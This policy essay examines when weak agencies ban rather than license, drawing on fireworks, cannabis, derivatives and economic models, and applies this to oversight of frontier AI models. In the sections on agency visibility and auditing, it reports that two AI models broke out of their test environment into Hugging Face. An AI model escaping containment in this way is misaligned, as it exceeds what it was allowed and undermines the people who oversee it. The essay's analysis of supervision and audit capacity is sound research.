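# When agencies ban because they cannot supervise, and what this means for frontier AI

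## Bans, licences and the limits of enforcement

Agencies sometimes ban an activity because they cannot supervise it. An agency may be able to tell whether people are doing something but lack the inspectors, information or legal powers to tell whether they are doing it safely or honestly. Officials have given reasons of this kind for bans on derivatives, gambling, cryptocurrency and new drugs, and governments later replaced many of those bans with licences. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. Few governments can test the most capable AI models, two of which the US government suspended in June 2026, and proposals to prohibit, license or inspect such models all depend on what an agency could detect and prove in practice.

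### Ban, licence and supervision

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of regulation, and *What Is Regulation* quotes several who doubt that one is possible. Narrower terms such as "ban" and "licence" are easier to define, and a recent Dutch rule on fireworks shows how they differ.

A ban, or prohibition, forbids an activity outright, for everyone or for a whole class of people. The lower house of the Dutch parliament approved a ban on consumer fireworks in 2025, and according to NL Times' *Dutch consumer fireworks ban cleared to take effect this New Year's Eve* (2026), the responsible state secretary signed it off the next summer. Since 1 August 2026, nobody may import or possess any fireworks except the lightest kinds. The ban is a bright-line rule, meaning that an observer can see a breach without judging quality or intent. An officer who hears a rocket at midnight does not need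 to ask who sold it or how carefully its owner lit it.

Licensing forbids an activity except to those an authority has approved. If a Dutch town wants a midnight fireworks display and lets one trained firm fire the professional-grade rockets, its officials have to read applications, decide what counts as trained, and turn some firms down. Supervision means continuing to check those who hold a licence, with the power to correct or stop them. An inspector might visit the place where the firm stores its rockets before the display, measure the distance between the launch tubes and the crowd on the night, and call off the show if the wind turns. Without supervision, the town would check the firm only once, before granting the licence.

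Real rules often combine these approaches. *Occupations*, from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against needless licensing, sets out a range of options between no rule and a full licence. Under a British plan for American XL bully dogs, owners would first have to register, neuter, muzzle and insure their dogs, and a ban would follow (The Japan Times, 2023). The muzzle requirement is also a bright line, since anyone in the park can see whether a dog is muzzled.

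A ban also has to be enforced. Dutch police said that an extensive enforcement plan had been a condition of introducing the fireworks ban (Darroch 2026, *Police step up campaign to stop illegal fireworks at New Year*). But as the first New Year's Eve under the ban approached, the justice minister conceded that police numbers were unchanged and that border checks would get no extra money (Comiteau 2026, *Van Weel*).

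### Four ways to be unable to enforce

Enforcement capacity is an agency's ability to detect, prove and punish breaches, given its staff, information and legal reach. When officials say they "cannot enforce" a rule, they may mean any of four things, which call for very different remedies.

The agency may have too few staff. When California and Oregon legalised cannabis, the licensing offices could not keep up. Reason Foundation's *Occupational and Business Licensing of Recreational Marijuana* reports that the Los Angeles department had three people and said it needed four times as many, and that Oregon's regulator stopped taking new applications in June 2018 to work through its backlog. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that argues against heavy licensing, but these are the agencies' own statements. Funding can fix a staff shortage, and Los Angeles soon got 21 new posts.

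An agency may be unable to see the activity it regulates. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the EU's AI law, complained that Brussels had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Brussels gained the power to demand information from model developers only on 2 August. Agencies find out about such activity through reporting duties, inspections and whistleblowers, and extra staff are of little use without that information.

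An agency may lack legal authority over the actors it needs to supervise. Dutch police can stop a van once it has crossed the border, but they have no authority over the German warehouse that loaded it. Domestic law can also limit an agency's reach. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report only "critical safety incidents", which the statute defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the Hugging Face break-in therefore triggered no mandatory report.

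An agency may also lack an agreed standard for judging what it sees. Such a standard exists for cars. A US agency crashes vehicles carrying dummies into walls, publishes the results and uses them to set national safety rules. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this with AI, where testing looks very different. Researchers still disagree about what an effective AI audit consists of, and hiring more inspectors would not settle that disagreement.

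A ban helps with some of these problems more than others. The agency no longer needs a standard for judging how well people act. A ban also saves staff time on applications and inspections, but not on patrols and prosecutions. It helps the agency detect activity only when that activity is hard to hide, such as a rocket launch rather than a private bet. It does not extend the agency's legal reach to sellers abroad, even when their location was the reason for the ban.

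### Chokepoints, displacement and regulatory competition

An agency that cannot watch everyone looks for a chokepoint, an intermediary such as a bank or a chip supplier through which the activity must pass and where the agency can stop it. Dutch police, for example, watch border crossings and check vehicles previously used to bring in illegal fireworks. For AI, the usual candidates are the chips and data centres that training requires. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal that companies report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs to the government. This method takes less effort because the agency monitors a few targets instead of thousands, but it fails when people find a way around the chokepoint.

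Displacement is the movement of a banned activity to illegal, foreign or substitute suppliers. *Seven men arrested as police step up illegal fireworks crackdown* (Darroch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dutch police arrested seven men who were carrying 2,600 kilograms of fireworks from Germany. The goods were professional-grade and already illegal before the new ban in August, so the haul is evidence of a smuggling trade but not of how much the ban added to it. Licensing can also cause displacement if it is slow or expensive. California's cannabis bureau warned in a budget request that delays might keep sellers in the illegal market. The usual measure of displacement is the channelling rate, the share of an activity that takes place with licensed suppliers. In AI, the likeliest substitute for a restricted model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make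 it work, for anyone to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of these six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber skills, so a user shut out of the newest closed model could fall back on one with roughly the cyber skills of a closed model from half a year earlier.

Regulatory competition is pressure on a jurisdiction to loosen a rule because others allow the activity and gain business from it. An example would be the Dutch parliament lifting the ban because shopkeepers had lost their December trade to German shops. Regulatory competition concerns how lawmakers respond, whereas displacement is the movement of buyers to other jurisdictions. A repeal that follows a neighbour's licence can look like competition even when both governments have simply learned the same lesson or face the same budget shortfall. Establishing competition requires evidence that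 lawmakers cited the lost business, or at least that the loss was large enough for them to have noticed.

### When is a ban enforcement-driven?

An agency's claim that it cannot enforce its rules is not enough to show that it can't, because the claim can excuse past failures and support a request for money. The California bureau's warning about delays appeared in a funding request. Before attributing a ban to weak enforcement, we therefore need to ask three questions.

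Statements an agency made at the time of a ban are better evidence of its reasons than later recollections, and a specific complaint ("we have no way to inspect these firms' books") is better evidence than a general one about risk.

Budgets, staff numbers relative to the number of firms, outside audits and hostile questioning in a legislature can confirm or refute an agency's claim that it lacks the means to supervise. How the agency acts after it gets those means is also evidence. If it banned something because it lacked staff or standards, it should be willing to reconsider the ban once it has them.

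Morality, industry lobbying or a dispute between agencies may explain a ban as well as weak supervision does, or better. Legislators who think gambling is wrong would forbid it even if the agency had enough inspectors. An established industry may want a rival kept out, and one agency may prohibit an activity that another would otherwise take over. Most bans have several causes, so researchers can usually only judge how much the agency's weakness mattered, by asking whether the ban would have happened even if the agency had been strong.

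The Dutch fireworks ban fails this test. One of the two parties that proposed it is the Partij voor de Dieren (Party for the Animals), which suggests concerns other than police capacity. The demand for an enforcement plan is also evidence against the idea that officials banned fireworks because they could not police them. The American ban on commodity options in 1978 is a much stronger candidate. The AI suspension of June 2026 is harder to place, since Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes it to a "war of influence" among people close to the president.

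### Frontier models and the bodies that inspect them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In pre-training, a program with an enormous number of adjustable weights learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in text that represents nearly the whole internet. Post-training then shapes the model, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Because the model's abilities emerge from this process and are not programmed directly, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it.

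Few developers can afford to train frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American developers at five to ten. So small a group is much easier to supervise than all the people who might light a firework.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to identify these models with a compute threshold, a legally set number of training operations above which duties or bans apply. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the American threshold as 10^26 operations and the European one as 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the threshold is less clear than it looks, because a regulator must decide whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted. A threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's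 o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below the threshold, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Models of its type do better still when they get more computing time for each question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Inspectors have to run a model at length to find out what it can do. Goyal and colleagues list three things an inspector needs: access to the model, data (in practice, the number of questions the inspector may ask it) and computing power. The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had little of any of these. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. Testing also takes money. Staff at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found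 that models need far more tokens to solve harder tasks, so a test with a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate a model's ability.

Governments differ in which of these things they lack. The British institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. By its own count, it has tested over 30 of them, but it relies on developers' willingness to cooperate.

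The American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its funding at about $15 million including a temporary loan, and estimates that it would need $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned to it. A technical expert costs around $350,000 a year, including overheads, and the best command more than the normal federal pay scale allows. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, such as those it signed in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an official remit that includes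 protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad but no power to license anyone.

The European Union has the legal reach that the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the office is short of staff, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a policy specialist at the nonprofit SaferAI said that so small a team should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

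### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether weak agencies are right to ban, and one kind cannot replace another. An economic or strategic model shows what follows from its assumptions. *Meek Models*, for example, assumes that returns to ever larger training runs diminish. Smaller AI models then catch up, so limits on total compute may fail to keep frontier abilities in a few hands. This is a reason to check whether returns do diminish. Economic and strategic models can show that a ban would be sensible for a weak enforcer, but finding out whether any real agency reasoned that way requires archival evidence.

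Agency records (budgets, hearings, audits and published findings) are the closest evidence of motive, though they have the bias towards pleading poverty already described. They can also become unavailable. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office released his letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), and by November the Associated Press was reporting that publication had stopped. Comparing cases from several fields helps to correct for the peculiarities of one agency's records. Caulkins argues in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets* that some myths about prohibition are easy to believe when looking at only one field.

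Data on seizures, prices, deaths or channelling rates show what happened after a ban, but they are hard to interpret because people hide banned activity. A rise in fireworks seizures could mean more smuggling or more police at the border. To begin to tell which, researchers must compare the figures with those from a place that had no ban, or with the trend before the ban.

In a feasibility study, Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of AI audit, using about 3,000 small models that they trained themselves and four large language models. More questions and computing power helped most in estimating bias between groups. Auditors needed to see the model's internal calculations to catch a developer who passed off a false response as the model's own. An agency without full access may therefore be able to compensate with more questions and computing power on some tasks but not on others. However,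 the researchers trained their auditing programs on cases with known answers, which an inspector will seldom have for a new frontier model.

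## Economic models of when a weak enforcer should ban

Economists usually advise governments to tax a harmful activity instead of forbidding it. Suppose each factory's smoke does damage worth 6 to its neighbours. Under a tax of 6, a factory that gains 10 by running pays the tax and keeps running, while one that gains only 2 shuts down, and society would want both results. A ban would close both factories. But the advice assumes that the government can find out who owes the tax, which a weak agency often can't do.

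### Why a ban can beat a tax

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, examined how the standard advice to tax an activity rather than ban it changes when detection costs money. Their main example is the American "blue laws", which forbid liquor sales on Sundays. A state could instead put an extra tax on Sunday sales, so that people who badly wanted a bottle could still buy one. But shopkeepers would then record Sunday's sales as Saturday's or bribe the tax collector, and an inspector would have to go through the books to prove anything. Many inspectors wouldn't bother. With a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop. Neighbours can also report an open shop, but they can't tell whether it has paid its Sunday tax.

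In the model, the enforcer may be an inspector, a neighbour or a rival firm, and gains A from every conviction. Proving a breach in court costs c. A firm that defies a ban is visible, so finding it costs nothing, but finding one that has evaded its tax costs a further K. A share β of the firms gains B from polluting, and the rest gain a smaller amount b. Every firm does the same damage t, which lies between b and B. Glaeser and Shleifer also assume that an industry in which everyone pollutes is worse than no industry (βB + (1 − β)b − t < 0).

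As an invented example, suppose a quarter of the firms resemble the factory that gains 10 and the rest resemble the one that gains 2. The average gain is 4 and the damage is 6, so an unregulated industry costs society 2 per firm. Suppose also that proving a breach costs 2 and finding a tax cheat costs another 5. If an enforcer gains less than 2 from a conviction, nobody enforces either a tax or a ban, and society loses 2 per firm. If the enforcer gains more than 7, the tax works and only the high-gain quarter of firms keeps operating, for an average benefit of 1 per firm. Between 2 and 7, enforcers will pursue breaches of a ban but not of a tax. A ban then closes the whole industry and yields zero, which is worse than a working tax but better than losing 2.

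Some firms cheat even when the tax works, because enforcers stop searching once cheats are too rare to make searching worthwhile. The share of cheats settles at K/(A − c), which is half of the remaining firms if A is 12. (The paper labels this fraction the share who pay, but its equation gives the share who cheat.) The tax still sorts the firms correctly, because enforcers search just often enough for the expected fine to equal the tax, and a firm that gains only 2 would rather close.

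Glaeser and Shleifer argue against paying enforcers more for each conviction, because larger rewards tempt them to bring bad cases and convict innocent people. Another advantage of a bright-line rule is that an inspector's superiors can see whether the inspector is doing the job.

The same reasoning extends to licences if K stands for the cost of telling a sound licence-holder from a dangerous one. An agency in the middle band can catch people who operate without a licence, but not licence-holders who abuse theirs. The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that an unregulated industry does more harm than good. If it does more good than harm, an agency in the middle band should leave it alone. The second is that breaches are easy to see, because only then does a ban take few resources to enforce. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing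 abroad, the banks went on borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms.

### When the banned trade hides

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, objected that Glaeser and Shleifer say little about how a government cuts the quantity of an illegal good. The government has to find and punish suppliers who are trying to hide. Those suppliers charge more to make up for the expense of hiding, the goods they lose to confiscation and the risk of prison, and consumption falls only as far as buyers respond to the higher price.

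Economists measure that response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Estimates for illegal drugs are unreliable but centre on about −0.5. At that elasticity, enforcement that raises the price by 10 per cent cuts consumption by 5 per cent, so users spend roughly 5 per cent more in total. In a competitive market, suppliers' spending on production, smuggling and evasion equals what users pay. Tougher enforcement therefore reduces drug use but draws more resources into the drug trade.

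In Becker and colleagues' model, if the elasticity of demand is between 0 and −1 and a little more consumption still has some value to society, the best amount of enforcement is none, even if catching suppliers costs the government nothing. With an elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to the users. Even at −1.5, the government should do nothing unless the social value of the last unit is below a third of its price. Inelastic supply weakens the case for enforcement further, because a given enforcement effort then raises the price less.

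Becker and colleagues then compare the ban with a tax on a legal good. Say a drug costs 1 to produce legally, and the best possible enforcement of a ban raises the street price to 5. The government legalises the drug, sets a tax of just under 4, and threatens anyone who sells without paying it with the same enforcement. Underground sellers still have costs of 5, and legal sellers can undercut them slightly, so the underground trade disappears. Consumption stays about the same as under the ban, and the government now pays only to maintain the threat. It can also raise the tax and the penalties for untaxed sellers together until people consume less than they did under the ban. The argument depends on the government being free to choose those penalties, and on legalisation not increasing demand much by itself. Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence on the second condition is unclear.

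The two papers differ mainly in how they assume a legal market affects detection. Becker and colleagues assume that police can threaten untaxed sellers as effectively after legalisation as before. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, K is the cost of telling taxed goods from untaxed ones, and it arises only when some of the trade is legal. For example, an officer who could arrest anyone selling cannabis under a ban must check where it came from after legalisation. A ban therefore suits activities that are hard to hide and whose legal form would make the illegal form harder to detect. Taxes and licences work better where suppliers can hide even under a ban and buyers will pay nearly any price.

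A ban also changes who the suppliers are. After American Prohibition began, most legal brewers and distillers left the industry, and firms better at dodging or bribing the police replaced them.

### The fixed cost of running an agency

A licensing office needs examiners, application forms and an appeals process before it handles its first case. *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (Mulligan and Shleifer, 2005) models these fixed costs. In the model, a community adopts a regulation only if the number of cases it would settle, multiplied by the net gain per case, exceeds the fixed cost of setting up and running it. If an office costs 5 million a year and brings a net gain of 100,000 for each firm it supervises, it is worth having for 60 firms but not for 20.

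To test the model, Mulligan and Shleifer measured the volume of statute law in 37 American states. A state with twice the population had about a quarter more law. Delaware and Wyoming have similar populations and similar amounts of law, although Delaware is far more densely settled. More populous countries were also more likely to have conscription, which needs medical boards, exemption rules and a way to find draft dodgers, no matter how few soldiers it supplies. These findings are correlations, and the volume of law is a crude measure of regulation.

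A ban needs no examiners, so its fixed cost should be lower than that of licensing, and a small country may sensibly ban what a large one licenses. Mulligan and Shleifer did not make this comparison, but their model suggests why the small country may later lift its ban without any pressure from regulatory competition. Imitators in the model face lower fixed costs because they can learn from places that went first, for example by using a neighbour's licensing handbook.

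*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from a standard, whose content a court or agency settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Rules cost more to create, because somebody has to work out details such as the right speed limit, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily learn what it requires.

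Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act, not by its level of detail, so a flat ban and a 400-page licensing manual are both rules. An agency with no agreed way to judge an activity can write the ban but not yet the manual, though the ban will also forbid harmless conduct. It could instead adopt a standard and punish harm after the event, but that helps little if the harm is too large for the culprit to repay.

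### Holding a rule with few punishments

An agency may be able to see every breach and still lack the means to punish them all. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department, describes how offences can overwhelm a fixed capacity to punish. When more people offend, each one runs a smaller risk of punishment, which encourages more people to offend. The same laws and police can therefore coexist with a lot of crime or very little, depending on how much there was to begin with.

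Kleiman later worked with Beau Kilmer on a formal version, and Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains it with a two-player game. Obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If Al alone breaks the rule, he loses $15 for certain. If both break it, each has an even chance of punishment and an expected loss of $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. Al moves first and knows Bob will copy him, so both break the rule. If the enforcer could punish two people per round, both would obey and it would punish nobody.

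The enforcer can get the same result without the extra capacity by announcing that if both break the rule, it will penalize Al. Al then obeys, and Bob obeys too because he would be the only offender. In theory this works for a list of any length, since nobody wants to be the first offender on it.

With 100 firms and an agency that can punish ten of them a year, the same figures produce a tipping point at fifteen offenders. If twelve firms break the rule, each faces an expected penalty of $12.50, more than the $10 it saves, and the number of offenders falls. If thirty break it, the expected penalty is $5, and more firms join in. A small agency can therefore enforce a ban on something that hardly any firms do yet, but may be unable to impose the same ban once the practice has spread.

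Announcing whom it will punish first helps an agency enforce licence conditions as well as bans, so a shortage of staff to punish offenders is by itself a weak reason to prefer a ban. The announcement helps only if the agency can see who broke the rule.

### A worked example

A hypothetical industry has 100 firms. Sixty are sound, and each brings society a benefit of 1. Forty are harmful, and each causes society a loss of 3. The agency can't tell them apart without examining them. It can examine k firms, picked at random, and it stops every harmful firm it examines.

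Under licensing, all 100 firms may operate until the agency stops them. The sound ones contribute 60. The harmful ones would cost 120 if nobody checked, and the agency removes a fraction k/100 of that. Licensing therefore yields:

60 − 120(1 − k/100)

Under a ban, the sound firms obey and leave, but a share s of the harmful firms keeps operating, so the ban yields −120s. Licensing does better than the ban when k is above 100(0.5 − s).

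| Share of harmful firms that carry on (s) | Yield of the ban | Licensing wins when k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | −30 | 25 |
| 0.4 | −48 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −60 | 0 |

If everyone obeys the ban, the agency must be able to examine half the industry before licensing is the better choice. If a quarter of the harmful firms carry on, the threshold falls to 25 examinations. Once s, the share that carries on, reaches 0.5, licensing is at least as good as a ban even if the agency has no inspectors, because the ban gives up 60 in benefits and prevents at most 60 in harm. An agency's weakness therefore does not settle whether it should ban, because an agency too weak to supervise may also be too weak to enforce a ban.

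The example assumes that inspectors never make a mistake. If they recognise only half of the harmful firms they examine, the agency needs twice as many examinations, or 50 when s is 0.25. An agency with staff but no reliable test is in this position.

The model also undervalues licensing because it leaves out deterrence, which is central to the theory that Polinsky and Shavell (2005) survey in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. Suppose a harmful firm gains 2 by operating and pays a fine of 25 if an inspector catches it. With only ten examinations the expected fine is 2.5, which exceeds the gain, so all forty harmful firms stay away and licensing yields the full 60. But deterrence can fail if firms don't have enough money to pay a fine that large.

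Agencies also have options other than banning or choosing firms at random. In *Crises and Capital Requirements in Banking* (Morrison and White, 2005), a regulator that screens banks poorly can partly compensate by requiring them to hold more capital. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes that AI developers choose from a menu of licences that work like bets, with terms set so that a developer whose model breaks the rules should expect to lose. Choosing a licence commits the developer to its model's compliance. The full menu is infinite, so the paper uses statistical hypothesis tests to build a practical one. This scheme lets the agency use what developers know about their own models, but it still depends on a test that can tell compliant models from noncompliant ones.

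### Foreign suppliers in the same formula

If an agency can examine 15 firms and a quarter of the harmful firms ignore a ban (s = 0.25), the ban yields −30 and licensing yields −42, so the ban is better. Suppose suppliers abroad, over whom the agency has no authority, then start selling to the customers that sound domestic firms had to abandon, raising s to 0.45. The ban now yields −54 while licensing still yields −42, so licensing is better, even though the agency is no weaker and nobody has lobbied. For this agency, licensing becomes the better policy once s exceeds 0.35.

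This depends on the ban being what brings in the foreign suppliers. If they would do the same damage under licensing, that damage cancels out of the comparison. An official who defends a licence by pointing to illegal foreign websites therefore has to show that fewer people would use those sites if licensed firms were available. How many buyers a ban displaces in practice has to be measured.

Regulatory competition needs a different model. In *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, a Bank of England working paper, Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024) model two regulators who care about both stability and growth. Some banks are willing to move, others only threaten to, and the regulators can't tell which are bluffing. If one regulator cares far more about growth than the other, the stricter regulator lets the mobile banks go, and both set the rules they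 would have chosen without competition. They deregulate to attract banks when their priorities are close. Strengthening the stricter regulator's growth objective makes both looser, whereas strengthening the growth-minded regulator's objective makes its rival compete less.

The rules never fall to the level the banks would like best, because each regulator still bears the cost of bank failures at home. That assumption may not hold for AI, where much of the harm from a badly supervised model could fall on other countries.

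Competition can also strengthen the case for a ban. *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation* (2008), Morrison and White's summary of a model in which some regulators are better than others, describes a "cherry-picking" effect. Good banks prefer the skilled regulator, which leaves the weaker country with a smaller and worse banking sector. If 20 of the 60 sound firms in the constructed example move to a better-supervised neighbour and take their benefits with them, licensing is better than a ban only when k is above about 67 − 100s. With s at 0.25, the threshold rises from 25 examinations to about 42. Common international rules help the weaker country keep its good banks, but they shrink the sector in the better-regulated one.

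### One very large harm

Suppose one of the forty harmful firms would do damage of 1,083 instead of 3, and the agency doesn't know which one. Total potential harm rises tenfold, from 120 to 1,200. Licensing then yields 60 − 1,200(1 − k/100) on average and the ban yields −1,200s, so licensing is better only when k is above 100(0.95 − s).

With s at 0.25, the number of examinations above which licensing is better than a ban rises from 25 to 70. With s at 0.5, licensing previously could not do worse than a ban, but now the agency must examine more than 45 firms for licensing to be better. As the possible harm grows further, the benefit from the sound firms stops mattering, and the better policy is the one more likely to stop the one dangerous firm. An agency that examines 30 firms has a 30 per cent chance of stopping it, compared with 75 per cent for a ban that a quarter of harmful firms ignore.

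The 75 per cent figure depends on the dangerous firm being as likely to obey the ban as the others. If it is the firm most determined to continue, or is beyond the agency's reach, its chance of ignoring the ban might be 90 per cent, and 30 inspections would work better than a ban. So a ban on frontier AI would make most sense if the danger comes from large, visible companies. It would be much less effective against a developer abroad or a secret project, and would still remove whatever the visible companies contribute.

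Averages also don't account for irreversibility. A society can absorb many small losses and adjust its rules after each one, but a large enough harm would leave it no chance to adjust. This is a reason for more caution than the formula implies, although the formula can't be used to calculate how much more.

### Learning, growing and politics

The formula describes a single moment, but agencies learn and grow. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns over time how dangerous a new technology is. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. The published version adds that faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

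A temporary ban can give a regulator time to learn about a system's risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that a tax equal to the expected harm fails when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. In the proposed solution, the regulator first decides whether an AI system may go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it. This works only if the regulator can interpret the trial and the system can be withdrawn, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers.

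Whether a ban helps an agency grow is less clear. In the original figures, with s at 0.25 and an agency that can examine only 10 firms, the ban loses 30 a year and licensing 48, so the ban looks better. But suppose the agency learns only by supervising, and each year of licensing lets it examine 10 more firms. Licensing then loses 48, 36, 24 and 12 in its first four years, the same total as the ban, and is ahead from the fifth year. A weak agency that bans and never builds the capacity to supervise can stay weak permanently, and its weakness will keep justifying the ban. If the agency could hire and train during the ban, it should ban first and license from the third or fourth year. Licensing in order to learn is also a poor choice if one of the harms in those early years might be irreversible.

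Politics can override these economic considerations. Glaeser and Shleifer assume a benevolent government. They mention the rival theory that established firms favour limits on quantity because these keep newcomers out, and reply that it can't explain Sunday closing or hunting seasons, which bind everyone alike, though it could easily explain other bans. Becker and colleagues allow that interest groups may be behind the war on drugs. In Mulligan and Shleifer's model, the gain that determines whether a regulation exists is its value in the political marketplace, where people without a vote or a voice count for little. Sound firms closed by a ban may be among them, since a firm that has left the industry has little reason to keep paying lobbyists.

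## Derivatives: the 1978 options ban and later cases

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets, licensed sellers of commodity options for eighteen months before it banned most of the trade in June 1978. It therefore tried both policies that the economic models compare, on many of the same firms, and congressional auditors recorded how the licensing went.

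### What Americans were buying

A future is a standard, exchange-traded contract to deliver a set quantity of a commodity in a later month at a price agreed now. Both sides must go through with it. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at an agreed price. The buyer pays a fee, called the premium, at the start.

Suppose a coffee roaster will need 10,000 pounds of coffee in December and the price is $2 a pound. If the roaster buys a future at $2 and the price rises to $2.50, the roaster saves $5,000. If the price falls to $1.50, the roaster overpays by $5,000 and has to make extra deposits with the exchange as the price drops. An option to buy at $2 might cost 20 cents a pound, or $2,000. The roaster then gains $3,000 if the price rises to $2.50, and loses only the $2,000 premium if it falls.

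That limit on losses attracted small investors. Options also suited swindlers, because customers paid in full up front and learned only months later whether the seller could pay.

In 1936 Congress banned options on a list of American farm products that did not include silver, copper, coffee, cocoa or sugar. When prices for these commodities became volatile in the early 1970s, firms began selling the American public options on them. *The Regulation of Commodity Options* (Lower, 1978) explains why these "London options" were risky even though the London exchanges were sound. A clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and holds deposits from the seller, guaranteed many of the London contracts, but only to the exchange's own members. American customers had only a broker's promise and could not tell whether the broker had bought an option at all.

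Goldstein-Samuelson, a firm that started in 1971 with $800, sold commodity options without buying anything to cover them. It used new customers' money to pay earlier ones and had an estimated gross income of $45 million by the end of 1972. Then commodity prices rose so far that it couldn't pay its customers' winnings. It went bankrupt in 1973 and left as much as $85 million in unpaid claims. State officials, who treated the options as securities, put it and a number of its imitators out of business.

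### Eighteen months of licensing

Congress created the CFTC in 1974 and gave it sole authority over commodity options, largely shutting out the states and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The CFTC had about 450 staff. The SEC and the state securities offices together had at least 3,500, according to GAO's *Regulation of Commodity Futures Markets* (1978), an audit by the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress.

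The CFTC could have banned the sales when it opened in 1975, but its advisory committee recommended against a ban. Of the seven members who worked on options, five had ties to exchanges or firms that hoped to trade them. One public member dissented and warned that the agency's "limited staff" would struggle to police off-exchange sales. In September 1976 the commissioners rejected a temporary suspension by four to one and decided to license the sellers instead.

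Firms and their salespeople had to register, and firms had to hold at least $50,000 in working capital, open their books to inspectors and disclose their charges. The most important rule required a dealer to keep 90 per cent of each customer's money in a separate account in the United States. The dealer also had to send payment for the option to London, so it needed nearly the same sum twice, and the commissioners expected the weakest firms to give up. The vice-chairman guessed that the rules would remove 90 to 95 per cent of the incentive to stay in the business. The CFTC planned to replace them with a fuller scheme in about three months.

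A federal judge blocked the separate-account rule before the CFTC could enforce it. An appeals court upheld the rule in April 1977, but several of the largest dealers avoided it until November, when the Supreme Court declined to hear their case. The CFTC had set no standard of training or experience for judging the roughly 500 salespeople who applied for registration as the deadline approached. It registered some firms that were seriously short of capital and some people whose records would have justified refusing them. It also had no reporting system for options, so it knew little about how much trading there was or who took part.

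Lloyd Carr & Co. sold options without registering. It began in mid-1976 with $2,000, and within eighteen months it had twelve offices, more than 700 employees and estimated sales of over $50 million a year. Lower cites a report that it charged $6,360 for an option that other dealers sold for $1,800. The CFTC went to court in Boston in February 1977, but the judge twice refused a temporary order against the firm. A judge in Michigan finally granted one that November. After marshals arrested the owner in January 1978, the FBI discovered that "James Carr" was an escaped convict named Alan Abrahams. Time's *Commodities Cop Cannonaded* put his customers' alleged losses at perhaps $25 million.

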